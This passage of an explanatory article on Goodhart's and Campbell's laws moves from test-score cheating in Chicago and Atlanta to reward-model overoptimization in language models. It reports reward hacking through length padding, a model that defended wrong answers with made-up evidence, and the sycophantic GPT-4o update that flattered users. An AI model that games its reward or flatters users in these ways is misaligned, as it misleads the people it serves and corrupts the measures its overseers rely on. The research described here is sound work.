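Retesting also helps to separate cheating from regressional error, since a lucky score should drop on the second test. In maths, the classes with large gains and normal answers lost 3.3 points. Randomly chosen classes lost 2.3 across the two subjects, so luck seems to account for only about one of the 3.3 points. The classes most likely to have cheated lost 10.7 points in maths and 16.2 in reading.

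Cheating also responded to pressure. From 1996, Chicago put schools on probation if fewer than 15% of their students reached national norms in reading, and it soon stopped promoting students in some grades who failed to reach minimum scores. Using their strictest definition, Jacob and Levitt identified cheating in 1.1% of classrooms on any one test. In classes one standard deviation below average, the probation policy raised the rate by 0.43 percentage points and the promotion policy raised it by about 0.65. Classes one standard deviation above average showed no significant change. Milder pressure would therefore have reduced the cheating, although the failure was not extremal. Pressure also affects how hard people try to beat the measure, so a failure that shrinks under milder pressure is not necessarily extremal.

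### One act, several labels

In Manheim and Garrabrant's example, a teacher who changes grades is a case of causal Goodhart if she is the regulator and adversarial Goodhart if she is an agent. The same distinction applies to a teacher who corrects an answer sheet. In Atlanta, the district was the regulator and the teacher was an agent who wanted to keep her job, so the case is adversarial. It is specifically a cobra effect, because the district created her motive when it tied her job to the scores.

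The mark on the answer sheet is the same in both cases, and so is the mechanism, since Manheim and Garrabrant describe the normal cobra effect as an agent manipulating a metric. In their model, the agent finds and changes a cause of the proxy that was constant or unobserved when the regulator first studied the system. Corrections by adults fit this description because, while little depended on the scores, the district could assume that the marks on a sheet were the student's own.

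A school system has several layers, so the same person can be both a regulator and an agent. The principal at Parks was a regulator to his teachers and an agent to the district. Hall was a regulator when she set the targets, but she was an agent to the school board. She received tens of thousands of dollars in bonuses based on the reported results. The investigators concluded that she knew or should have known about the cheating. She died before the verdicts.

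The choice of role matters because it suggests a remedy. A teacher who has misled only herself can stop, but a district misled by its teachers needs monitors or somebody else to handle the answer sheets. Jacob and Levitt thought safeguards like those used for college admission tests could greatly reduce this kind of cheating at fairly low cost.

### Coaching within the rules

Safeguards do not prevent coaching. The Chicago test had no penalty for guessing, so students could only gain by answering every question. With four options per question, a student who guesses at eight questions instead of leaving them blank gains two marks on average without learning anything about the subject. In many Chicago classrooms, almost every student's sheet ended in a long run of the same letter. Jacob and Levitt suspected that teachers had filled in the blanks, but they left this out of their estimate, partly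 because a teacher could claim to have told the students in advance to answer "C" when in doubt. The sheets would look the same whether the teacher had tampered with them or coached the students in this way.

Districts that changed tests provide evidence that preparation inflates scores. In 1991, Daniel Koretz, Robert Linn and colleagues reported that scores in a large urban district fell sharply when a new test replaced a familiar one, then recovered over the next few years. When the researchers gave the old test to later students, they scored lower than earlier students had when it counted. Some of the original gain was therefore specific to the test, although a drop like this does not show how much came from coaching and how much from cheating.

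Manheim and Garrabrant use training in test technique to illustrate shared cause intervention, because technique raises scores on two tests at once. Whether this subtype applies depends on how one defines the goal. The example fits well if the goal is a result on another test, such as a college entrance exam. If the goal is knowledge of history, technique is not a shared cause, because it raises the score without adding to that knowledge.

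Jacob and Levitt also cite studies of schools that served more calories on test days and suspended disruptive students during testing. If we treat the district as the regulator, we can sort these acts as follows.

| Act | What it changes | Closest label |
|---|---|---|
| Adults correct the answer sheets | The score | Cobra effect by metric manipulation |
| Students guess instead of leaving blanks | The score | Cobra effect by metric manipulation, within the rules |
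| Teachers train general test technique | Scores on several tests | Cobra effect through a shared cause |
| The school serves more calories on test day | Performance on the day | Cobra effect through an intermediary |
| The school suspends disruptive students | Who takes the test | Non-causal cobra effect |

The labels distinguish how a score rises, but not whether the conduct was honest. Guessing, which is sensible, and correcting a student's answer sheet, which is fraud, both raise the score without raising knowledge.

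### Campbell's law and its formal model

The American social scientist Donald Campbell stated his law in *Assessing the Impact of Planned Social Change* (1976, reprinted in 1979), with schools among the institutions he had in mind. He wrote that the more people rely on a social statistic to make decisions, the stronger the pressure to corrupt it and the more likely it is "to distort and corrupt the social processes it is intended to monitor." He thought achievement tests could be good indicators when teachers aimed at general competence, but would lose their value and distort teaching once the scores became the aim.

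By these dates, Goodhart published first, in 1975. But in *There ought to be a law!* (2018), Jeffery Rodamar of the US Department of Education argued that Campbell came first, because versions of Campbell's idea go back to 1969. Manheim and Garrabrant accept that this is arguable, and Manheim later wrote that Campbell seems to have discovered the concept first.

In the formal model that Manheim and Garrabrant named after Campbell's law, a regulator and an agent each select on a proxy. The regulator wants V and selects on U = V + X, where X is error. The agent wants W, knows that the regulator will select on U, and moves first by selecting on W × X. To see why the agent would use this proxy, suppose there are four options, and V is 1 in all of them.

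| Option | Agent's goal W | Error X | Agent's proxy W × X | Regulator's proxy V + X |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 2 | 4 | 3 |
| B | 2 | −2 | −4 | −1 |
| C | −2 | 2 | −4 | 3 |
| D | −2 | −2 | 4 | −1 |

The agent removes B and C, which have the lowest values of W × X. This doesn't help the agent at first, because the average W of A and D is zero, the same as the average of all four. But the regulator then picks A, which has the higher U, and the agent gets W = 2. If the agent had done nothing, the regulator would have had no reason to prefer A to C, and the agent's expected W would have been zero.

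The regulator loses nothing in this example because V never varies. With a larger set of options, the agent tends to select those where X is far from zero. Error then makes up more of a high U, and the regulator gets less V.

Manheim and Garrabrant say that if X is normally distributed, W and W × X have zero correlation across all options and a positive correlation among those the regulator selects. The correlation across all options is zero only if X also has a mean of zero, because when W and X are independent, the covariance of W and W × X is the mean of X times the variance of W. For example, if W has mean 0, X has mean 1, and both have variance 1, the correlation is 0.71.

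The second half holds because the regulator's selection raises the average of X. Suppose V, W and X are independent and normally distributed with mean 0 and variance 1, and the regulator accepts options with U above 3. Among these options, the average X is about 1.75, and the correlation between W and W × X is about 0.92.

Atlanta does not fit this model very well, although commentators often use it as an example of Campbell's law. In the model, the agent has its own goal before the regulator offers any incentive, and it only selects. Atlanta's teachers responded to an incentive the district had created, and they intervened by altering the answer sheets. Under the 2018 scheme, their conduct is closer to the cobra effect than to the subtype named after Campbell.

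### Damage to the goal

Correcting a student's answer sheet doesn't change what the student knows. It breaks only the link between knowledge and score. This matches the first part of Campbell's law and Manheim and Garrabrant's definition of a Goodhart effect, a collapse of the statistical relation between goal and proxy. The second part of Campbell's law is that the process itself gets worse. *Goodhart’s and Campbell’s Law are different* (2026) makes a similar distinction between Goodhart's law, which describes the value of a measure, and Campbell's law, which describes the pressure and corruption that a measure causes.

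Schools use test scores to decide who needs help. Suppose a student whose true score is 40 would get extra lessons worth 5 points if her reported score were below 50. Somebody changes the reported score to 60, so she never gets the lessons. A year later her true score is still 40, when it could have been 45. The label "metric manipulation" describes the 20-point gap between her reported and true scores, but not the 5 points she missed.

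*The Long‐Run Effects of Teacher Cheating on Student Outcomes* (Sass, Apperson and Bueno, 2015) tried to measure losses like these in Atlanta. It estimated that 7,064 of the 11,553 students in flagged classrooms in 2009 had probably had answers changed in at least one subject. These students later did worse in reading and English, by about a quarter to a half of what a middle school student normally gains in a year. Results for maths were mixed, and there was little or no evidence of an effect on attendance or behaviour.

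The estimate has two weaknesses. Erasures reveal only changes made after the test, so if a teacher pointed a student to the answers, that student's score could look honest. Sass and colleagues also measured ability by each student's first honest score, so the estimate may miss any harm already present in that score.

Apperson, Bueno and Sass (2016), in *Do the Cheated Ever Prosper?*, found that later scores fell partly because students had less access to remedial help. The 2015 report suggests that teachers may put less effort into teaching when they know they can alter the scores afterwards, but it gives no direct evidence that this happened in Atlanta.

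Inflated scores can help some students and harm others. Teachers in New York inflated results on the Regents exams, which students take in high school. The economist Thomas Dee told Education Week (2016) that a student close to dropping out was clearly better off with the higher score. But Dee and his colleagues found that students who had been heading for an advanced diploma were less likely to take and pass advanced maths later.

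None of the four categories covers this kind of damage. The formal definition of a cobra effect requires only that the proxy stop tracking the goal, even though the cobra story ends with more cobras than before. The categories treat the goal, V, as something that the proxy, U, measures well or badly. In a school, next year's V also depends on what people do with this year's U, so a false score can lower V even when falsifying it did no direct harm.

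The damage to individual students does not show that learning fell across Atlanta. In *Campbell's Law, Cheating, and Atlanta's NAEP Score Gains*, Aldeman points to the National Assessment of Educational Progress, a test that carries no stakes for schools and is much harder to manipulate. Among the places Aldeman compared, Atlanta had the largest gains in eighth-grade maths during Hall's tenure and tied for the largest in eighth-grade reading. Altering CRCT sheets could not have produced these gains. Averages can also rise when the student population changes, so the gains do not prove that the targets worked. But they are consistent with some teachers teaching better under pressure while others cheated.

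### Gaming and improvement

A regulator would like to reward the teachers who taught better without rewarding the ones who cheated. *Strategic Classification is Causal Modeling in Disguise* (John Miller, Smitha Milli and Moritz Hardt, 2020) studies this problem. When people know the rule used to judge them, they change the features it measures. The paper calls the change improvement if it also changes the outcome the rule is meant to predict, and gaming if it does not. Telling the two apart therefore requires knowing what causes the outcome.

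Manheim gives the example of a teacher who notices that students who ask questions learn more, so she decides to base part of the grade on the number of questions asked. Suppose each extra question per week goes with five more points on the final exam. The teacher's records could look identical under two different explanations. Asking questions may clear up confusion and so produce the five points, or curious students may both ask more and learn more, in which case the questions themselves add nothing.

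Once questions count towards the grade, students ask more of them. Exam results rise if questions cause learning. But if curiosity was behind both the questions and the good exam results, the extra questions are gaming, and Manheim adds that they may even get in the way of learning. Anyone who could reliably predict that the reward would produce learning would also know that questions cause learning. Miller and his co-authors use this idea in their main proof. A method that always found rules to reward improvement could also be used to discover causes, so designing such rules unavoidably involves causal inference.

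It is clear without a causal study that correcting a student's answer sheet teaches the student nothing. Coaching is harder to judge, because working through old exam papers might improve a student's reading or only her familiarity with the exam. The Chicago retest could not show which, because a student who has learned test-taking techniques can use them again on the retest. To find out, a district would have to coach some randomly chosen classes and not others, then give all of them an unfamiliar test of the same subject.

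## Longer answers from language models trained on a reward model

Companies that train language models can run controlled experiments that schools and central banks rarely can. They can optimize a proxy weakly or strongly, measure the goal separately, and start again from the same model. The proxy is usually the score from a reward model, which predicts which of two answers a person would prefer. Training on this score tends to make answers longer, even when a question needs only a short reply.

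In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured how a reward model's score diverges from the preferences it is supposed to predict. They discussed their results under each of the four Goodhart categories. This seems to be the fullest attempt so far to connect measured failures to the categories.

### The gold model

This kind of experiment needs a great many human judgements, which are expensive, so Gao and his co-authors at OpenAI used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of people. This "gold" model marked the better answer in each of 100,000 pairs. They used 90,000 of these comparisons to train smaller proxy models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, and kept the rest for testing. They then used each proxy to improve a language model's answers and scored the new answers with the gold model. The gold score is the goal V, and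 the smaller model's score is the proxy U.

The researchers raised the proxy score in two ways. In best-of-n sampling, which is selection, the language model writes n answers to the same prompt and the researchers keep the one with the highest proxy score. Reinforcement learning is intervention because training changes the language model so that it writes higher-scoring answers.

To measure how far the answers had moved from those of the original model, they used the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which compares two probability distributions. For best-of-n it equals log n − (n − 1)/n, which is 5.9 for 1,000 answers and 10.0 for 60,000. If d is the square root of this divergence, the gold scores follow these curves:

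best-of-n: V = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: V = d(α − β log d)

The original model's average score is zero on this scale. Alpha determines how steeply the gold score rises, and beta determines how soon it starts to fall. With invented values of α = 1 and β = 0.2, for example, the best-of-n score peaks at 1.25 when d is 2.5, which takes about 1,400 answers per prompt. The score returns to zero when d reaches 5.

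Gao and his co-authors chose the best-of-n formula using data on up to 1,000 answers, then tested it on up to 60,000, and it predicted the new results well. Larger proxies and more training data gave better gold scores, although proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons did little better than chance. Replacing the 1.2-billion-parameter language model with a 6-billion-parameter one barely changed the gap between proxy and gold scores or the distance at which the gold score peaked.

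### Why normal noise cannot explain the fall

In the basic regressional model with normal noise, each extra unit of U raises the expected V by a fixed, positive fraction of a unit. Such noise can make the gold score rise more slowly than the proxy score, but cannot make the gold score fall. Gao and colleagues prove that nearly the same result holds for non-normal noise that stays within narrow limits.

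The gold score did fall under both best-of-n and reinforcement learning, so either the noise violated these assumptions or something other than noise contributed to the fall.

Gao and his co-authors attribute the alpha term to regressional Goodhart. The proxy score grows roughly in proportion to d, so they interpret the difference between its slope and alpha as the loss caused by noise. They attribute the beta term mostly to extremal Goodhart, because optimized answers move away from the kind the proxy was trained on. Beta was smaller for larger proxies, which they take as a sign that larger reward models are more robust. They leave out adversarial effects because they think the models were too weak to produce them.

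This assignment is plausible, but the curves do not prove it. A straight line fit the proxy scores poorly, so the slope to compare with alpha is uncertain. The researchers also rescaled each proxy so that its confidence matched the gold model's preferences on held-out comparisons. This probably removes some of the shortfall from noise, since a noisy proxy would shrink more than a precise one. The remaining gap between the two slopes is therefore hard to interpret as noise alone.

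### Two explanations for long answers

The paper uses answer length as an example of both extremal and causal Goodhart. In the extremal example, longer answers are always better in the proxy's training data, so the proxy learns to reward length. Optimization then produces answers longer than any in that data, and the extra length stops improving them. In the causal example, a third factor such as informativeness makes an answer both longer and better. The proxy learns to reward length, and the language model produces longer answers that are no better.

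Gao and his co-authors did not measure length in this study, but they mention seeing optimized models write very long answers in other experiments in the same setting, even when a short answer would have been preferable.

Researchers could distinguish between simple versions of the two explanations by lengthening answers without making them more informative, then asking people to judge the results.

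| Change | If length helps up to a point | If informativeness drives both |
|---|---|---|
| Lengthen a short answer | Quality rises | No change |
| Lengthen a very long answer | No change, or quality falls | No change |
| Pick the longer of two ordinary answers | Quality rises on average | Quality rises on average |

Both explanations give the same result in the last row, because naturally long answers tend to be more informative. Suppose quality equals informativeness, and length equals informativeness plus the effect of a writer's habits, where informativeness and habits each have a variance of 1. An answer that is 3 units longer than average is then 1.5 units better on average, as in the basic regressional example. This supports the paper's claim that causal effects would look like regressional ones in its data, at least for best-of-n. But if training teaches a model to pad every answer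 by 3 units, quality does not rise.

The paper uses the causal label more broadly than Manheim and Garrabrant, who require somebody to intervene. Gao and his co-authors describe selecting on length and treat causal Goodhart as a generalization of regressional Goodhart. Garrabrant's test, which is to sample high-scoring cases instead of producing them, is more useful for their data. Best-of-n does this, and the gold score still fell, so causal Goodhart in Garrabrant's sense cannot be the whole explanation.

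A simulation in *Causality as the Statistical Conscience of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) helps show that the causal explanation also depends on noise. In it, a hidden variable affects both the quality of an answer's content and the answer's length. People care only about content, but the reward model receives a noisy measure of content and the exact length.

If every independent part of the simulation has a variance of 1, and preference is twice the content plus noise, the best prediction gives measured content a weight of 1.2 and length a weight of 0.4. The weight on length improves the prediction because length contains some information about content that the noisy measure missed. With a perfect measure of content, the weights would be 2 and 0. But a language model that can optimize for the score gains 4 points by adding 10 units of padding that nobody wanted. The failure is regressional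 in origin, since length has a weight only because of measurement noise, and causal in how the language model exploits that weight.

### What retraining can fix

The split between alpha and beta does lead to a practical prediction. Developers often train in rounds. They collect new comparisons on the current model's answers, train a new reward model on them, and continue. If k rounds each cover an equal share of the distance d, Gao and colleagues calculate that the final gold score under reinforcement learning is

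V = d(α − β log d + β log k)

Compared with a single round, this adds βd log k. More rounds offset the beta term and leave the alpha term as it was.

This example uses invented values of α = 1, β = 0.3 and a total distance of 20. In one round, the gold score peaks at about 3.1 when d is 10.3, then falls to 2.0 by the end. In four rounds of distance 5, each round stops well before the peak and adds about 2.6, which brings the total to 10.3. If the proxy score rises by 1.5 per unit of distance, it reaches 30.

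| Rounds | Gold score | Shortfall from the alpha term | Shortfall from the beta term |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.0 | 10 | 18.0 |
| 2 | 6.2 | 10 | 13.8 |
| 4 | 10.3 | 10 | 9.7 |
| 8 | 14.5 | 10 | 5.5 |

The last column would reach zero at 20 rounds and turn negative after that, but a shortfall can't be negative. Gao and his co-authors accept that the formula can hold only up to some number of rounds.

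A developer who believed this table would retrain to reduce the beta shortfall and look for a more accurate reward model to reduce the alpha shortfall. The extremal label helps explain why retraining should work, because new comparisons bring the unusual answers into the range the proxy is trained on. But the calculation assumes that alpha and beta stay the same from round to round, so the finding that retraining does not affect alpha is partly an assumption. The researchers left experiments with several rounds to future work.

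The causal label fits this scheme badly. If causal effects look regressional, they belong in the alpha term, which retraining is not supposed to change. But retraining should reduce padding. Once padded answers appear in the new comparisons and lose to shorter ones, length predicts quality less well, and the next reward model should give it less weight.

Retraining also cannot correct errors in the judgements themselves. In this experiment the gold model is right by definition, but real people sometimes choose an answer that only appears to be what they want. If the gold model gives long answers higher scores, as people tend to, padding could count as an improvement. The experiment leaves out errors in human judgement, which Gao and his co-authors call the main limitation of their work.

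### When noise alone causes a fall

The argument that noise cannot make the gold score fall depends on the noise being normal or tightly bounded. El-Mhamdi and Hoang analyse other distributions, with noise that is independent of the goal. If the goal is equally likely to take any value from 0 to 1 and the noise is exponentially distributed, the expected goal rises with the selection threshold and then levels off (their weak law). If the noise instead follows a power law, which makes enormous errors much more common, the expected goal rises and then falls back towards its starting average (their strong law).

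The fall has a simple cause. If a regulator accepts only options with U above a threshold m, an option with a low V needs a larger error to pass. Under a power law, the larger the error has to be, the further it is likely to overshoot. If the density of the error falls as x to the power −b, the expected proxy value of an accepted option with goal v is

m + (m − v) / (b − 2)

With b = 3.5 and m = 10, the expected value is 16.7 for the worst possible goal and 16.0 for the best. So among accepted options, those with higher scores now tend to be slightly worse.

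A high correlation between proxy and goal gives only limited protection. El-Mhamdi and Hoang suggest as a rough guide that, when the error is heavy-tailed, a regulator whose proxy has a correlation of 0.9 with the goal should select no fewer than about the top half. At 0.99 the limit is the top 14%, and selecting the top 1% safely would require a correlation of 0.99995.

Such a case is regressional under its model, because the same independent noise applies throughout, but it meets the test for an extremal failure, because weaker optimization prevents the fall. The terms for severity also vary. Majka and El-Mhamdi reserve "strong" for cases where the goal goes to its lowest possible value, so they class independent, heavy-tailed noise with a light-tailed goal as weak.

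Independent noise cannot push the expected goal below its starting average, so a gold score below zero would need another explanation. The best-of-n curve does fall below zero if extrapolated far enough, but that is weak evidence. A second reward model with independent errors would be a better check than scoring the same answer twice, because a reward model normally gives the same answer the same score each time.

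Kwa and colleagues looked for heavy tails in two open reward models. They had a chat model write 16,000 short texts, and the rewards were approximately normally distributed. They also searched for strings with unusually high rewards. The best one they found was very unlikely under the chat model. Using it 1% of the time would add more than 13 units of KL divergence and raise the average reward by less than 0.03. Neither result suggests that errors in these reward models had heavy tails.

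But if the tails are light and the error is independent of the goal, the goal should keep rising, so these measurements do not fit well with the fall that Gao and his co-authors saw. Kwa and his co-authors think the most likely explanation is that the error and the goal are not independent. Answers that score far too high on the proxy may have features that people actively dislike. They also say that a better search might find heavy tails, or that OpenAI's reward models might have had heavier tails than the open ones.

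They give an example of how much dependence matters. V is normal with variance 1. The error is normal with variance 4 when V is between −1 and 1, and zero otherwise. Although the proxy is right on average at every value of V and the errors have light tails, the expected goal rises and then falls.

| Options accepted | Expected V |
|---|---|
| All | 0 |
| U above 0 | 0.56 |
| U above 1 | 0.74 |
| U above 2 | 0.57 |
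| U above 3 | 0.34 |

An excellent option has to reach a high threshold on merit, which is rare, while a mediocre one can reach it through a large error. As the threshold rises, nearly all accepted options come from the noisy middle range. Kwa and his co-authors say the expected value of the goal approaches zero. A direct calculation gives a limit of 1, because options at the top of the noisy range need the smallest error to pass. In either case, the goal stops growing while the proxy rises without limit.

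A lighter tail can do more harm. In the example by Majka and El-Mhamdi in which large errors go with low values of the goal, raising the shape parameter from 3 to 4 makes the tail lighter but lowers the expected goal at a threshold of 100 from about 0.0001 to about 0.000001.

### A fall without noise

The true reward can also rise and then fall when the proxy has no random error. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Bai and colleagues, 2023) studied small artificial tasks, such as finding a route through a grid, and varied the task, the proxy and the amount of optimization pressure. The true reward rose and then fell in 19.3% of the experiments. These tasks are not a sample of real applications, so the figure shows only that such falls are common in simple settings and far from universal.

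They explain this geometrically, describing each possible way of behaving by how often it leads to each action in each situation. Together, these behaviours form a shape with flat sides, and the proxy and the true reward each increase steadily in a fixed direction across it. Training moves in the direction that raises the proxy fastest, so the true reward rises at first if the two directions are less than 90 degrees apart. When training reaches a side, it has to turn and move along it. The true reward can then start to fall only if the angle between the two reward directions is larger than the angle between the proxy's direction and a line perpendicular to that side, and even then it may keep rising. Training usually reaches more sides after the first, and the true reward may start to fall at any of these turns.

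The same geometry suggests a third explanation for long answers. Suppose an answer's content and padding both start at 0 and can each rise to at most 1. The proxy is content plus half the padding, and the goal is content minus half the padding.

| Stage | Content | Padding | Proxy | Goal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Content reaches its limit | 1 | 0.5 | 1.25 | 0.75 |
| End of training | 1 | 1 | 1.5 | 0.5 |

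At first, training adds two units of content for every unit of padding, and answers improve. Once the model cannot add more content, padding is the only way to raise the score, and answers get worse. Each unit of padding does the same harm throughout, but at first the added content outweighs it.

This failure is closest to extremal Goodhart and resembles Garrabrant's disc, where the limits of what is possible also force a choice between proxy and goal. But neither of Manheim and Garrabrant's extremal subtypes fits well, because the proxy's error on padding was as large at the start as at the end, and no new process took over.

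Karwowski and colleagues also derive a rule for when to stop training. If a developer knows the largest possible angle between the proxy and the true reward, training can stop as soon as the proxy's gain per step is too small to guarantee that the true reward is still rising. In their experiments, this prevented every fall in the true reward. But because the rule assumes the worst case, it often stopped training while the true reward was still improving, and on average it lost between 10% and 44% of the reward, depending on the task. In the language-model experiments, Gao and colleagues found that a penalty for moving away from the original model worked like early stopping and did not improve the gold score at any given distance from that model.

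### Length bias in current models

*Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, describes the same general pattern of overoptimization in newer systems. It occurs in reinforcement learning, in selection among finished answers, and in direct preference optimization (DPO). DPO trains a language model on people's comparisons without a separate reward model, so overoptimization can occur even without an explicit proxy. According to the survey, padding, flattery and made-up reasoning are complementary ways to raise a score, and together they widen the gap between proxy and goal.

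*Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) repeats the gold-model design with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion. It increases the number of comparisons from 600 to 300,000 and finds that a curve based on the square root of the logarithm of that number fits well. If the gain in reward were proportional to this square root, 500 times as many comparisons would raise the gain by only about 40%. Collecting more data would then be a slow way to improve an inaccurate proxy. The curve does not show whether alpha and beta correspond to separate mechanisms.

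Reward models also still tend to give longer answers higher scores. *One Bias After Another* (2026) reports rank correlations between reward and length of about 0.27 to 0.47, even in models trained to have no length bias. Longer answers may be better on average, so this correlation doesn't prove that the scores are wrong. The effect of training a language model on these scores is easier to judge.

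*Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs* (2026) trained Qwen3-8B, an open language model with 8 billion parameters, in two ways. Under a standard reinforcement learning method, its average answer on the Arena-Hard-Auto benchmark grew from 1,171 to 2,343 tokens (words or parts of words). With a reward rescaled to discourage unnecessary length, the average was 1,178 tokens, and the benchmark score still rose from 77.2 to 92.8. With the rescaled reward, answers grew longer early in training, then shortened as their quality levelled off.

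The model did not need to double the length of its answers to improve. This would be expected if length has no effect on quality, or if it helps only up to a point that answers of 1,171 tokens had already passed. A test that starts with very short answers could distinguish between these explanations. The benchmark is also imperfect, because another language model scores the answers and may have its own length bias.

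*Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) cites 2025 work by Bu and colleagues suggesting that length reflects more than informativeness, and that developers lose something by taking it out of the reward. Bu and colleagues tried two corrections, one that balanced the lengths of answers in the training data and one that separated length from the rest of the reward. Both weakened the link between reward and length, but the corrected reward models became worse at predicting people's preferences overall. On prompts where people favoured the longer answer, their failure rate more than doubled. Length therefore seems to matter to people for some questions and not for others, so a single "length bias" label would be wrong for some prompts.

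*Reward Bias Substitution* adds that reward models rely on several features that tend to occur together, each of which is some evidence of quality. If a developer removes only the reward for length, training can push harder on the other features. In one of its examples, a model learned to defend wrong answers with more convincing made-up evidence. People approved of its answers more often, although the answers were hardly more correct.

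## The flattering GPT-4o update of April 2025

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, and withdrew it within days because it flattered users. The updated model praised bad ideas, and OpenAI found that it also validated doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. Researchers call this behaviour sycophancy. Unlike the experiments on answer length, this case involved a product with 500 million weekly users and no gold model to measure how good the answers really were.

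OpenAI's first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, blamed too much attention to short-term feedback. The company published a fuller account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), on 2 May. Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025), in *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, later added details from interviews with more than 40 current and former employees.

### What changed in training

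OpenAI fine-tunes a model on examples of good answers, then applies reinforcement learning. The reward combines several signals, such as whether an answer is correct, whether it is safe and whether users like it. Engineers test many small adjustments separately and combine them into one model.

The April update combined changes to user feedback, memory and data freshness, among others. One change added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of ChatGPT's answers. OpenAI said each change had looked beneficial on its own. Its early assessment was that together they had weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It thought the ratings had probably amplified the shift, because users sometimes favour agreeable answers. OpenAI didn't say what the primary signal was or how much weight any signal had.

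Hill and Valentino-DeVries report a simpler finding, that OpenAI had given too much weight to exchanges that users liked. The two explanations are compatible, because giving one signal more weight leaves relatively less for the others.

### Why the update shipped

Engineers made many candidate versions and kept the handful that scored best on tests of intelligence and safety. They then gave these to some users in A/B tests, which compare how people respond to different versions. A version known internally as HH won.

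| Check | Result for the update |
|---|---|
| Offline tests on fixed sets of questions | Generally good |
| A/B tests | Users preferred its answers and were more likely to return daily |
| Expert testers | Some said that it felt slightly off |
| Test for sycophancy | None in the launch process |

Accounts differ on how clearly testers warned about sycophancy. OpenAI says nobody explicitly flagged it during hands-on testing, and that some testers were more concerned about tone and style. But employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone found HH too eager to validate users and set up a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy. If the employees are right, a team at OpenAI identified the problem before the launch and was overruled.

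OpenAI says it went ahead with the update because the users who tried it liked it. The software developer Simon Willison thought the biggest mistake was following automated tests and A/B tests over the testers' judgment.

The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday, OpenAI could see that something was wrong, and that night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions given to the model in every conversation. On Monday 28 April it began restoring a version from late March, which took about 24 hours. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had included that version when he complained that the last couple of updates were too sycophantic.

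### The goal and the proxies

OpenAI's Model Spec, its published description of how its models should behave, discourages sycophancy. This suggests that the goal was honest help and that approval was a proxy for it. But Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that the rate at which people returned to ChatGPT had become an important internal measure by April 2025. If OpenAI's goal was regular use, the A/B test measured it fairly directly, and HH did well. OpenAI called the launch a mistake despite those results, so honest help is the better choice for V.

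OpenAI optimized for approval twice. It first trained the model on the ratings, which was intervention because it changed how the model wrote. It then picked the version called HH from a handful of finished candidates, which was selection. Garrabrant's sampling test for causal Goodhart doesn't separate the two here, because OpenAI selected from models it had already trained.

### Noise, excess or a side route

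Ratings are a noisy measure of helpfulness. People may press thumbs-down because they are in a bad mood or misread the answer. Random errors like these largely cancel out in a large sample. Averaging a million independent ratings makes the standard error a thousand times smaller than for one rating, but it doesn't remove any extra approval for flattery. Chance may have contributed to HH's win in the A/B test, and repeating the test would have shown how much. But chance is unlikely to explain why the model became more flattering.

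On the extremal reading, a little encouragement helps people, but training pushed it beyond the range where it helps. To test this, OpenAI would have to train the same model under weaker and stronger pressure, then have people judge how helpful each version is. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, a 2026 paper, identifies two settings that such a test could vary: how strongly training pushes a model towards high rewards, and how many answers best-of-n sampling chooses from. OpenAI published no such comparison.

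The nearest public experiment comes from Meta. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) trained a small language model, Llama 3.2 3B, on rewards from another model that graded answers by written criteria. They chose 20 values that seemed likely to encourage sycophancy, such as supportiveness and social harmony. For each value, they trained one model to pursue it and another to pursue its opposite. They then measured inappropriate agreement, which means failing to challenge a claim that needs correction.

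| Training steps | Extra inappropriate agreement when training favoured the value (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| 10 | 0.34 |
| 250 | 1.07 |
| 500 | 1.66 |
| 1,000 | 2.95 |

The gap grew throughout training, and there was no sign of a threshold below which agreement was harmless. But the experiment did not measure overall helpfulness, which could still have risen and then fallen. With 20 randomly chosen values, the effect went in both directions.

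On the causal reading, flattery raises approval without making answers more helpful. The direct test is to make answers more flattering and measure approval and help separately. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) came close to this in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, which reports three experiments with 2,405 participants. In two, people imagined being in a dispute in which an online forum had judged them wrong, and read a reply that either affirmed what they had done or agreed with the forum. In the third, people discussed a real conflict of their own with a sycophantic or non-sycophantic chatbot.

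| Effect of sycophantic replies | First imagined dispute study | Second imagined dispute study | Live chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belief in being right | +62% | +43% | +25% |
| Willingness to repair the relationship | −28% | −21% | −10% |

Participants rated the sycophantic replies about 9–15% higher in quality. If good advice should help people mend a relationship when they are at fault, these replies were less helpful despite their higher ratings. Because participants were randomly assigned, this is strong evidence that affirmation caused both effects. However, the replies differed in the advice they gave as well as in how much they flattered. Warmer wording had no significant effect on people's judgements about the conflict, so a model could become less effusive and still mislead its users.

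A model might learn to agree too much from human preference data. Bhattacharjee and colleagues graded how agreeable the answers were in three public datasets of human choices. They then compared the share of comparisons in which people preferred the more agreeable answer with the share in which they preferred the less agreeable one. The more agreeable answer led by 10.6 percentage points in HH-RLHF, which uses paid crowdworkers, and by 8.6 in Chatbot Arena, where website visitors vote on answers. It led by only 1.5 in Community Alignment, which samples people in five countries.

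Many of the larger differences came from cases where the user was right. A correct claim makes agreement both appropriate and popular, just as informativeness can make an answer both longer and better. A model that learns only that agreement earns approval will also agree with people who are wrong. This is causal Goodhart in the 2017 sense, with the user's correctness as the shared cause.

Some of the choices directly rewarded agreement with invalid claims. When users made invalid moral or interpersonal claims, the difference was 23.4 points in Chatbot Arena but −2.3 in Community Alignment. Whether approval favours flattery therefore depends on who gives it and what they are asked to judge. OpenAI did not publish the same breakdown of ChatGPT's ratings, which would show the kind of error it had trained on.

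The causal reading has the best support, although most of that support comes from outside OpenAI.

### Whether anyone was an adversary

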